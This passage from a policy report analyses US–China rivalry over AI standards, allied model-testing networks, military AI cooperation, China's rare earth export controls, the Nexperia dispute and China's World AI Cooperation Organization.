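The United States runs SC 42's secretariat through its national standards body, ANSI. ISO lists Wael Diab as the committee's chair until the end of 2027. Diab was a senior director at Huawei when the committee began work, so counting posts by country can miss a company's influence.

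China has more than 100 registered experts in SC 42 and leads two of its five working groups, on data and on computing methods, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). By December 2025 its experts had led six published documents and were leading five more. Of the six, only two are full international standards. Two are technical specifications, which are more provisional, and two are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements.

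Chinese officials give a much higher total of 78. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) counts 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities. Most of these must come from bodies other than SC 42, or from projects that began after SESEC's count. Official totals vary with the method of counting. In a November 2025 briefing that SESEC summarised, officials gave two totals, 1,079 and 532, for the international standards of all kinds that China had led over the same five years.

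Figures for ISO as a whole are easier to compare. The table uses March 2025 data from *China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch think tank Clingendael. A secretariat organises a committee's work and helps set its agenda.

| Country | ISO committees it takes part in | ISO secretariats |
|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
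| France | 651 | 82 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |
| Netherlands | 454 | 10 |

China takes part in the most committees, but the United States and the five allies in the table together hold 478 secretariats, more than five times China's 90. However, China's leadership posts at ISO, including those in working groups, rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024).

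Each country has one vote, regardless of how many experts it sends to meetings. China sent 29 to a meeting of SC 42's parent committee in Chengdu in November 2025, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee members voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

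The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 25 voting members for its May 2026 meeting. If only those 25 voted on a draft, it would need 17 votes in favor to pass, and 7 votes against would block it.

| Group | Votes | Could it block a draft? | Could it pass one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 13 treaty allies | 14 | Yes | No, three short |
| United States and its five allies outside the EU | 6 | No, one short | No |
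| EU members, including two that are not US allies | 10 | Yes | No |
| China and Russia | 2 | No, five short | No |

This count is simplified, since SC 42's own membership is different and other countries can vote on final drafts. Allies also do not always vote together. Clingendael reports that European votes are often split and China sometimes persuades other countries to follow its lead.

### Does China's participation bring influence?

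Research suggests that China's influence at ISO and the IEC has grown less than its participation. The United States Studies Centre cites a study for the US government that surveyed American industry and found that China's effective influence in the two bodies had increased only minimally as of 2022. The centre also compared countries' leadership posts with their output of patents and scientific articles. By both measures, China had fewer posts than its output would suggest, while European countries had more. Patents are an imperfect measure because Chinese subsidies encourage companies to file them.

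The ITU is a partial exception. Chinese companies' share of contributions to its telecommunications standards rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021, according to research the centre cites. Participants complained that dozens of low-quality proposals were overwhelming some committees. Clingendael links these proposals to Chinese payments for standards work, which reward quantity more reliably than quality.

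An international standard led by Chinese experts may still differ from China's own rules. Chinese experts lead SC 42's work on the risks of generative AI, and some are also drafting a domestic standard on the subject. SESEC reports that an Alibaba Cloud expert expected the Chinese version to borrow the international framework but change its technical content substantially. Beijing may want a prominent role in writing the international standard without being bound by it at home.

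China also spreads its standards through construction projects and agreements with individual governments. It has signed 65 documents on standards cooperation with 48 countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The high-speed railway between Jakarta and Bandung, for example, uses Chinese standards for everything from tunnels to signals. Chinese AI standards could spread in the same way if a Chinese company built a city's data centre and traffic system, since later suppliers would have to fit the existing design. The allies' votes at ISO would do little to prevent this.

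China's domestic chip standards could matter more for AI competition than its posts abroad. In April 2026 Chinese experts reviewed ten draft standards, including one for training a model on chips from several manufacturers. If that standard worked, a data centre could combine whatever Chinese chips it could get and depend less on Nvidia. But a draft standard for programming different chips in a common way received overwhelmingly negative feedback because many chipmakers could not meet it.

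American influence also comes from companies and industry groups. MLCommons, a US-based consortium that publishes widely used AI benchmarks, reports that two new ISO/IEC standards on AI testing refer to its work. A benchmark that developers already use has an advantage over one that a committee would have to invent.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Allied governments also cooperate on testing models. In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya and Singapore are partners rather than allies.

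Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint exercise, which tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on its ability in several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a hacking task at each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success 30 per cent of the time. An institute that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will record one 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Two governments could then disagree about whether the model is dangerous even though they measured the same ability.

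Singapore led a second exercise in 2025, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that AI graders did not always agree with human ones. A third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. It focused on how to run such tests, so its results are not a ranking of models.

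The network then changed its emphasis. The Trump administration had already renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

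The members have since agreed on more of how to test models. In February 2026 they published what they agreed on about automated tests, and in July they met in Seoul as they completed their first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide, which outside testing companies can also use, covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. The network plans to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

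China is not a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Chinese universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua, formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025, and Beijing now promotes rules through its World AI Cooperation Organization. China seems unlikely to be invited to join while the United States is a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of CAISI's participation.

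The network's members can still test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025. They have less control over whether Chinese developers use their methods. Access is also a problem among the members, as Britain found with the release of Mythos 5.1. The network gives them shared methods but no right to test a company's unreleased models.

### How much transatlantic disagreement costs

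The EU has set legal duties for AI developers, while the United States is promoting light regulation, including through its Declaration on AI Opportunity. This difference makes it harder for the two to offer companies a single set of rules.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Europe adopted it in 2026, but the Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports. An American company that already follows it may therefore also need to follow EN 18286 to get the AI Act's presumption of conformity. Much of the work probably overlaps, but the company would still have to document its compliance with both standards.

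Europe has struggled to write its own standards on time. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Earlier efforts to coordinate with Washington had made little progress. Critics dismissed one mechanism for sharing information on standards as little more than an agreement to exchange emails, according to the United States Studies Centre.

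The voting table shows that the United States and its other allies could not even block a draft without the EU countries, which could block one without American help.

Disagreement over regulation makes it harder for the allies to write common rules, but they can still block a Chinese proposal that most of them dislike. European countries that vote against an American proposal don't necessarily support a Chinese one, and China would still need support from many other countries to pass a standard. The EU's AI Act also applies to Chinese developers as well as American ones.

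Allies also find it easier to agree on measurements than on limits. The United States and the EU can use the same test for whether a model helps with cyberattacks, even if only the EU attaches legal duties to the result. This is probably why the testing network has survived the dispute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that Canada, Japan, Australia and EU countries could develop their own frameworks to counterbalance the tensions between the United States and China. These frameworks would keep much of the benefit of common standards but give the United States less influence over them.

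### Military AI in AUKUS and NATO

The regulatory dispute affects military cooperation less, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Armed forces also have a practical reason to cooperate on AI, because when allied units fight together, their systems need to exchange data and their commanders need to know how far they can trust one another's software.

Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. Its first part is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers other military technologies, including AI and autonomous vehicles.

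In April 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States used drones and ground vehicles at Upavon in England to find and track military targets. Their teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in flight. In a war, a model trained on one country's data to recognise a new enemy vehicle could soon help the others. Later that year, a trial in South Australia exposed robotic vehicles to electronic attacks, including interference with their navigation. The partners also planned to use common algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from one another's sonobuoys, floating sensors that detect submarines by sound.

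These trials showed that the countries could connect their systems and share models. The governments have published little about how often the models missed a target or identified the wrong one, so it is hard to judge how useful the models would be in combat.

American arms export rules were a major legal obstacle to sharing military technology. They cover technical data as well as weapons, so an American engineer could need a licence to discuss a controlled design with an Australian colleague. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia have been able to exchange many defence goods and data without individual licences. The exemption excludes certain sensitive technologies, and secrecy rules still apply.

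Secrecy is particularly difficult with AI because models need so much data. Images can reveal how well a sensor works, so the country that collected them may refuse to share them. It could share a trained model instead, but people can sometimes recover parts of the training data from it.

NATO took a step towards using a common AI system in March 2025, when it bought a version of Maven, made by the American company Palantir, for its operational command. Maven combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and uses AI to help officers find possible targets and plan operations. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after setting out its requirements.

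The best-known evidence of what Maven can do is a 2024 CSET study, which reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The result comes from exercises and does not measure how accurate the targeting was.

NATO members also have different legal duties. Most European members have ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets detailed rules for protecting civilians, but the United States has not. An attack that American rules allow could be illegal for a German crew, so officers can't simply accept another country's list of targets. Maven also makes NATO more dependent on Palantir, an American supplier that France is replacing in domestic intelligence.

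CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* identifies joint testing as an important but neglected part of military AI cooperation. It also finds that the main agreements under-represent allies and partners in the Indo-Pacific, the region where a war with China would be most likely. Australia is the only AUKUS member from that region, although in April 2024 the members said they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II.

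### China's military cooperation

Much less is public about China's military cooperation on AI. China and Russia have held joint exercises for two decades, and Chinese media reported that their forces used a joint command system in a 2021 exercise. In February 2024, officials from the two countries discussed the military use of AI. In 2025, the British think tank RUSI analysed leaked documents that described a Russian agreement to train a Chinese airborne battalion and supply it with equipment, including command vehicles. None of this shows that the two countries share AI models or train them on each other's data.

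Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China, may offer a closer example of sharing data in combat. After Pakistan's brief conflict with India in May 2025, a senior Indian general said that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian positions. Pakistan denied receiving such help, and the general did not say whether AI played any part.

China and Russia publish less about their military work than NATO countries do, so they may cooperate more closely than these examples suggest. But they have no equivalent of NATO's permanent joint command, where officers from many countries can use the same system every day.

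## China's rare earth controls and the Nexperia dispute

China can put pressure on American allies by restricting supplies their factories need. Since April 2025, exporters have needed Beijing's permission for each foreign sale of seven rare earths, metals refined mostly in China. In October 2025, China stopped chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company, from leaving the country, and within a month a Honda factory in Mexico had run out of parts.

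### Rare earths in chipmaking and data centres

The AI industry uses rare earths in many places, though only in small amounts. A lithography machine has to move a wafer at high speed and stop it within a few nanometres of the right position, which takes motors with very strong neodymium magnets. Adding dysprosium or terbium keeps such magnets from weakening when hot. Etching machines use plasma, a gas of charged particles that would eat into bare chamber walls, so toolmakers coat the walls with yttrium oxide. Some deposition machines fire ions at a solid block called a sputtering target, and the atoms they knock loose settle on the wafer as a thin film. Several kinds of target contain rare earths.

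China also controls gallium and germanium, two other metals that the industry uses.

| Material | Typical use | Chinese rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in motors | Licence required since April 2025 |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching machines | Licence required since April 2025 |
| Erbium, ytterbium | Amplifiers for optical cables between data centres; industrial lasers | Licence rule suspended until 10 January 2027 |
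| Neodymium, cerium | Magnets in hard drives; polishing compounds | No licence, unless a magnet also contains a controlled metal |
| Gallium, germanium | Power chips; optical fibre | Licence required since 2023; ban on sales to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027 |

### The April 2025 licences

China announced the export licence requirements on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. They cover samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, according to CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025), but the timing suggests the requirements were also retaliation. They apply to every destination, so Japanese and German buyers had to wait along with American ones.

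The buyer tells its Chinese supplier who will use the goods and for what purpose. The supplier then classifies the goods, applies to the ministry for an export license and declares them at customs, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains. The ministry has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide. It can slow one country's applications without announcing a ban, and it learns from the paperwork which foreign companies depend on which metals.

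According to the law firm Pillsbury, the ministry has said that electronic components made by further processing of magnets don't need a licence. A foreign manufacturer can therefore avoid the licensing delay by buying the finished component from a Chinese factory instead of the bare magnet, but doing so moves more of the work to China.

### The October rules and their American model

At the end of September 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half-owned by them. Ten days later, on 9 October, China published six notices, four of which added five more rare earths, refining equipment, industrial diamonds and battery materials to the licensing system. A fifth covered the know-how for refining rare earths and making magnets.

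The sixth, China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to companies outside China. They would have needed a Chinese licence to send any of these from one foreign country to another:

- listed rare earths, magnets and sputtering targets that came from China
- magnets, targets and magnet components made abroad, if listed Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value
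- listed goods made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology, even if the metal came from somewhere else, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains

A German company selling ASML a $20,000 motor component that contained $30 of Chinese dysprosium would have needed Beijing's permission to send it to the Netherlands. The dysprosium would be 0.15 per cent of the component's value, above the 0.1 per cent threshold. A complete EUV machine costs around $200 million, so it would have reached the threshold only if it contained $200,000 worth of the listed metals, and it probably contains less. But ASML can't finish the machine without the motor. Each seller also had to tell the next buyer what percentage of the value was Chinese, so the German company would have had to trace its magnets back to the refinery.

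The ministry would normally refuse sales to foreign military users. It would decide case by case on sales of goods used to make processors of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for producing either. The same review would apply to research on AI "with potential military uses", a phrase that the notice does not define and that officials could have applied to almost any advanced model. The chip thresholds would have covered TSMC's production of AI processors.

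*China's new restriction on rare earths*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, calls these thresholds almost identical to those in American controls. Most of the notice also resembles the American rules. Pillsbury labels the clause on Chinese technology a "Foreign Direct Product Rule", and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the ownership test mirrors the Affiliates Rule.

| | American controls | China's Notice 61 |
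|---|---|---|
| Home-country content that brings a foreign product under the rules | Usually 25% of value; 10% for a few embargoed countries; none needed for some chipmaking machines | 0.1% of value |
| Foreign goods made with home-country technology | Covered for certain buyers and destinations | Covered for every destination outside China |
| Firms half-owned by a listed company | Treated as listed | Refused in principle |
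| Threshold for processors | 16/14 nanometres | 14 nanometres |
| Threshold for flash memory | 128 layers | 256 layers |

The American rules and Notice 61 differ most in the destinations they cover. The American rules mainly restrict what other countries sell to China and to listed companies, while Notice 61 would have regulated trade between the Netherlands and Taiwan, or between Japan and South Korea, with no exemption for friendly governments. China has less power than the United States to punish foreign companies that ignore its rules. It can refuse them further supplies, but it can't easily match the fines and other financial penalties that Washington imposes on companies that do business in dollars.

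### The truce and its renewal in November 2026

Trump responded to the October notices by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 October 2025 he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea and they agreed on a truce. China suspended the six notices until 10 November 2026, and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade.

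Most of the controls China suspended had not yet taken effect. The April licensing requirements, which had already stopped factories, stayed in force, as did a ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. But China began to issue general licences, which let an exporter ship repeatedly to an approved customer and made the system easier for the companies that got them.

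Trump and Xi agreed to extend the truce when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and on 9 November, a day before its suspension of the October notices was due to expire, China's commerce ministry extended it until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US government extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension for American organisations that China had blacklisted in April 2025.

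Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Washington wanted easier access to rare earths, but Beijing left them out of its account of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The American rule on rented AI chips took effect the same day. China had threatened to retaliate against such restrictions, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium export ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

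Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. Short extensions suit that approach because they leave Beijing something to offer at the next meeting, expected at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They are much less useful to manufacturers, because a two-month extension lasts about as long as the ministry can take to review a single licence application. A company that ordered a newly listed metal on 9 November could not be sure which rules would apply when the metal arrived. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry for Notice 61 now gives 11 January 2027 as the starting date.

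### How the Dutch intervention in Nexperia stopped car factories

The truce also eased a dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands. Nexperia makes simple transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. It does not make AI chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global.

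The United States put Wingtech on its restricted list in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court documents show that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions if they could endanger Europe's supply of chips, but it left Wingtech's ownership in place. He cited serious failures in how Zhang ran Nexperia and denied acting on American instructions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang as a director and gave an independent administrator control of nearly all of Wingtech's voting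 rights.

China retaliated on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting. The ban was effective because, although Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester made most of the wafers, a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut up and packaged about 70 per cent of the finished chips. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers have to test a replacement before they can use it, which can take months.

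Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. It estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion). Bosch, the German car parts maker, cut working hours at several plants.

China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November, after the White House announced the change as part of the truce. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures and the split inside the company remained. Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying the plant had not paid for them, and the Chinese unit looked for wafers elsewhere.

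By late 2026 the two sides were suing each other in two countries:

- Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026).
- Nexperia brought a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam in November, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain in China, as Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects the allegations.
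- On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The electronics news site Evertiq reports in *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) that Nexperia's court-appointed managers are looking for new investors and adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech says the managers proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The managers deny planning to divide Nexperia, but they say Wingtech already controls the Chinese subsidiaries, so the company is already divided in practice.

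The dispute has badly hurt both sides. The Dutch government intervened to protect the supply of chips but set off a shortage. Wingtech lost effective control of its main business, and its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The Dutch did prevent Wingtech from running Nexperia's European factories, which may help in a later crisis, but they had underestimated how much Nexperia depended on one plant in Dongguan.

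### Prices, delays and missing metals

The April licence requirements had already caused a similar shortage. China's exports of rare earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. In early June the European association of car parts makers reported that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of several hundred licence applications, and that some European production lines had stopped.

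Prices outside China jumped, with the price of dysprosium in Europe tripling within a month to about $850 a kilogram, according to the commodity price tracker Argus. This added little to the cost of a finished product. If dysprosium makes up 4 per cent of a magnet's weight, the dysprosium in a kilogram of magnets cost about $11 before the increase and $34 after it. An electric car needs a kilogram or two of such magnets. Ford and Suzuki could easily have paid another $50 per car, but they could not get the parts.

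Yttrium became even scarcer. In November 2025, yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe, up from about $6 in January, while buyers in China paid about $7. The gap suggests that China's export licences caused the increase in Europe, since a worldwide shortage would have raised the Chinese price too.

Magnet exports recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes in August 2025, above the level of a year earlier. In November 2026, however, Reuters still described rare earth shipments as far below their level before the trade war escalated. Both can be true because the magnet total includes types that need no licence and sales to countries other than the United States, so it can be high even while buyers of yttrium or dysprosium face shortages.

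No company has publicly blamed the rare earth controls for stopping production of AI chips. Chipmakers and toolmakers use far less of these metals than carmakers do, and many hold stockpiles. ASML told investors in October 2025 that it was prepared for the short term. The October rules, which referred directly to advanced chips, might have strained those stockpiles, but China suspended the rules before their main parts took effect.

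### When other countries could replace Chinese supplies

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China held back supplies during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea. Japan built stockpiles, found ways to use less and helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, but this took more than a decade, and Japan still gets nearly all its dysprosium and terbium from China.

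The newer projects have more public money behind them. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with the American company MP Materials guarantees it a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the other $50, so China can't ruin the company by lowering prices. MP plans to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from 2028, about a sixth of what China exported in 2024. In Estonia, the Canadian company Neo opened a magnet factory in September 2025 with an initial capacity of 2,000 tonnes.

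Dysprosium, terbium and yttrium will take longer, because few deposits outside China and Myanmar contain much of them and few engineers elsewhere know how to separate them. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide commercially, in small quantities. China has banned exports of its separation technology since before the truce. One of the suspended October notices would also require a licence to help a foreign refinery by teaching, consulting or taking a job, according to Pillsbury. If the notice takes effect in January, new refineries will take longer to build.

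Governments are also building stockpiles. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a critical minerals reserve funded by about $12 billion in public loans and private money. A reserve for chipmaking would cost far less. Even at $270 a kilogram, 100 tonnes of yttrium oxide would cost $27 million. But most of the material would have to come from China, and the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against stockpiling.

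Given these plans and Japan's experience, other countries could probably make a substantial share of their own ordinary magnets by about 2030. For dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, the early to mid-2030s looks more realistic. The chip industry might secure its supply sooner, since it needs so little that a few small refineries could be enough if governments put it ahead of carmakers.

### Did the pressure divide American partners?

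In the short term, most governments negotiated separately with China. In June 2025 China offered European companies a "green channel" for faster licences, and in August it reportedly promised India relief. In the most important separate deal, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which it had adopted for its own security, in return for a pause in China's controls. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the United States is the hegemon, but China has that role in rare earths, and it won a concession from the country with the most leverage elsewhere in the AI stack.

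Partners benefited from the American deal because China suspended the October notices for every country. But they had no say in its terms, and it could end over a dispute that doesn't involve them. The Dutch government was in much the same position in the Nexperia settlement. It was still negotiating with Beijing when the White House announced that the exports would resume.

China has treated Japan more harshly. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to anyone who might add to its military strength. When China extended the gallium suspension for the United States in November, it was unclear whether Japan would get similar relief on rare earths, according to The News International's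 *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

China's pressure has led the United States and its partners to work together on new mineral supplies. The United States signed minerals agreements with Australia and Japan in October 2025, and more than fifty governments attended a meeting in Washington in February 2026 to discuss minimum prices and joint investment. Pax Silica brought partners together in the same way. China's October rules helped to cause this cooperation by threatening all countries at once, including those that had no quarrel with China.

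The allies have kept their own controls despite China's leverage. Japan and the Netherlands still restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, and The News International reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers halted some shipments to China after Washington's new rules in November. So far the partners have cooperated most on projects that will take several years to produce results. They have no agreement to share stockpiles or retaliate together if China cuts off one of them, and Japan would need that help now.

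## The World AI Cooperation Organization and China's partnership diplomacy

China can use rare earth controls to pressure other countries, but it also seeks their cooperation, mainly through partnerships rather than alliances. In July 2026 it added the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body based in Shanghai that any state can apply to join.

### Partnerships without alliances

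China's policy of avoiding alliances grew out of its bad experience with the Soviet Union. The two countries signed a defence treaty in 1950 and fought on their common border in 1969, and China let the treaty lapse in 1980. In 1982 the Communist Party adopted the principle that China would never attach itself to a great power or bloc. Brazil became China's first "strategic partner" in 1993, and in 2014 President Xi Jinping called for a worldwide network of partnerships.

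Beijing publishes no official ranking of partners, but the titles in its joint statements give a rough order.

| Grade, from lower to higher | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cooperative partnership | Netherlands |
| Strategic partnership | Canada, Costa Rica |
| Comprehensive strategic partnership | Australia, EU, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Comprehensive strategic cooperative partnership | Thailand, Vietnam |
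| "All-weather" partnership | Belarus, Ethiopia, Pakistan |
| Comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination | Russia |

In 2004, Premier Wen Jiabao explained the main terms China uses to describe its partnerships. "Comprehensive" means that the two sides cooperate in many fields, and "strategic" means that the relationship is long-term and does not depend on similar political systems. In practice, leaders agree to meet regularly and list areas for cooperation, and the partner usually restates its one-China position. No court or other body enforces these commitments.

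China's partnership titles give partners little protection, even from China itself. Australia had been a comprehensive strategic partner for six years when China restricted imports of its barley, wine and coal in 2020. Iran gained the same rank in 2016, but when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, China condemned the attacks and sent no forces.

Forming partnerships instead of alliances lets Beijing stay on good terms with countries that are hostile to each other. It has partnerships with both Iran and Saudi Arabia, and it had them with both Russia and Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. If it had allied with one country in either pair, it would probably have lost the other as a partner and might have been drawn into a war. The policy also suits governments that don't want to choose sides, including American allies such as Australia and Thailand.

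Chinese officials give the more principled reason that alliances divide the world into hostile camps, and they apply it to AI as well. In Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning says that AI should not be reserved for major countries. Critics reply that China has few allies partly because few countries want it as a protector, and several of its neighbours have territorial disputes with it. A partner with no guarantee of help also has little reason to take risks for China, such as refusing to sell a mineral to the United States.

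### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai treaty

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. The initiative called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. More than 120 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

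China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan to export American AI to its allies and partners. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join the organisation, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

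On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding treaty in Shanghai. Many more governments attended the conference that followed. About 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to its governance meeting, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Another eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. The membership list that SESEC published has only 37 names, so the comparisons below leave out the 38th.

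### How the organisation would work

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, has examined the treaty article by article. The treaty limits the organisation to civilian AI and creates a council of all members, which makes the decisions, and a secretariat, which carries them out. Any state can apply without meeting political or technical conditions, but the council has to approve each new member.

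The council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. Under these rules, the other members could outvote China. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying most of the technology.

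Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one for the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The council can adjust a country's contribution for its wealth. The organisation can also earn income from projects and accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided donors do not distort its aims. These rules would let the Chinese government or Chinese companies pay much more than the poorer members.

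The organisation has three priorities, which SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists:

- **Building AI skills and capacity** through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- **Matching supply with demand**, so that a country that wants an AI system for its hospitals or farms can find someone to provide it. This includes joint work on open-source AI.
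- **Supporting the United Nations**, including its Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

The treaty also makes coordinating technical standards one of the organisation's functions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that links post-Soviet communications authorities, puts this first in its own list of functions. If the World AI Cooperation Organization adopted Chinese standards, they could spread to its members without a vote at ISO.
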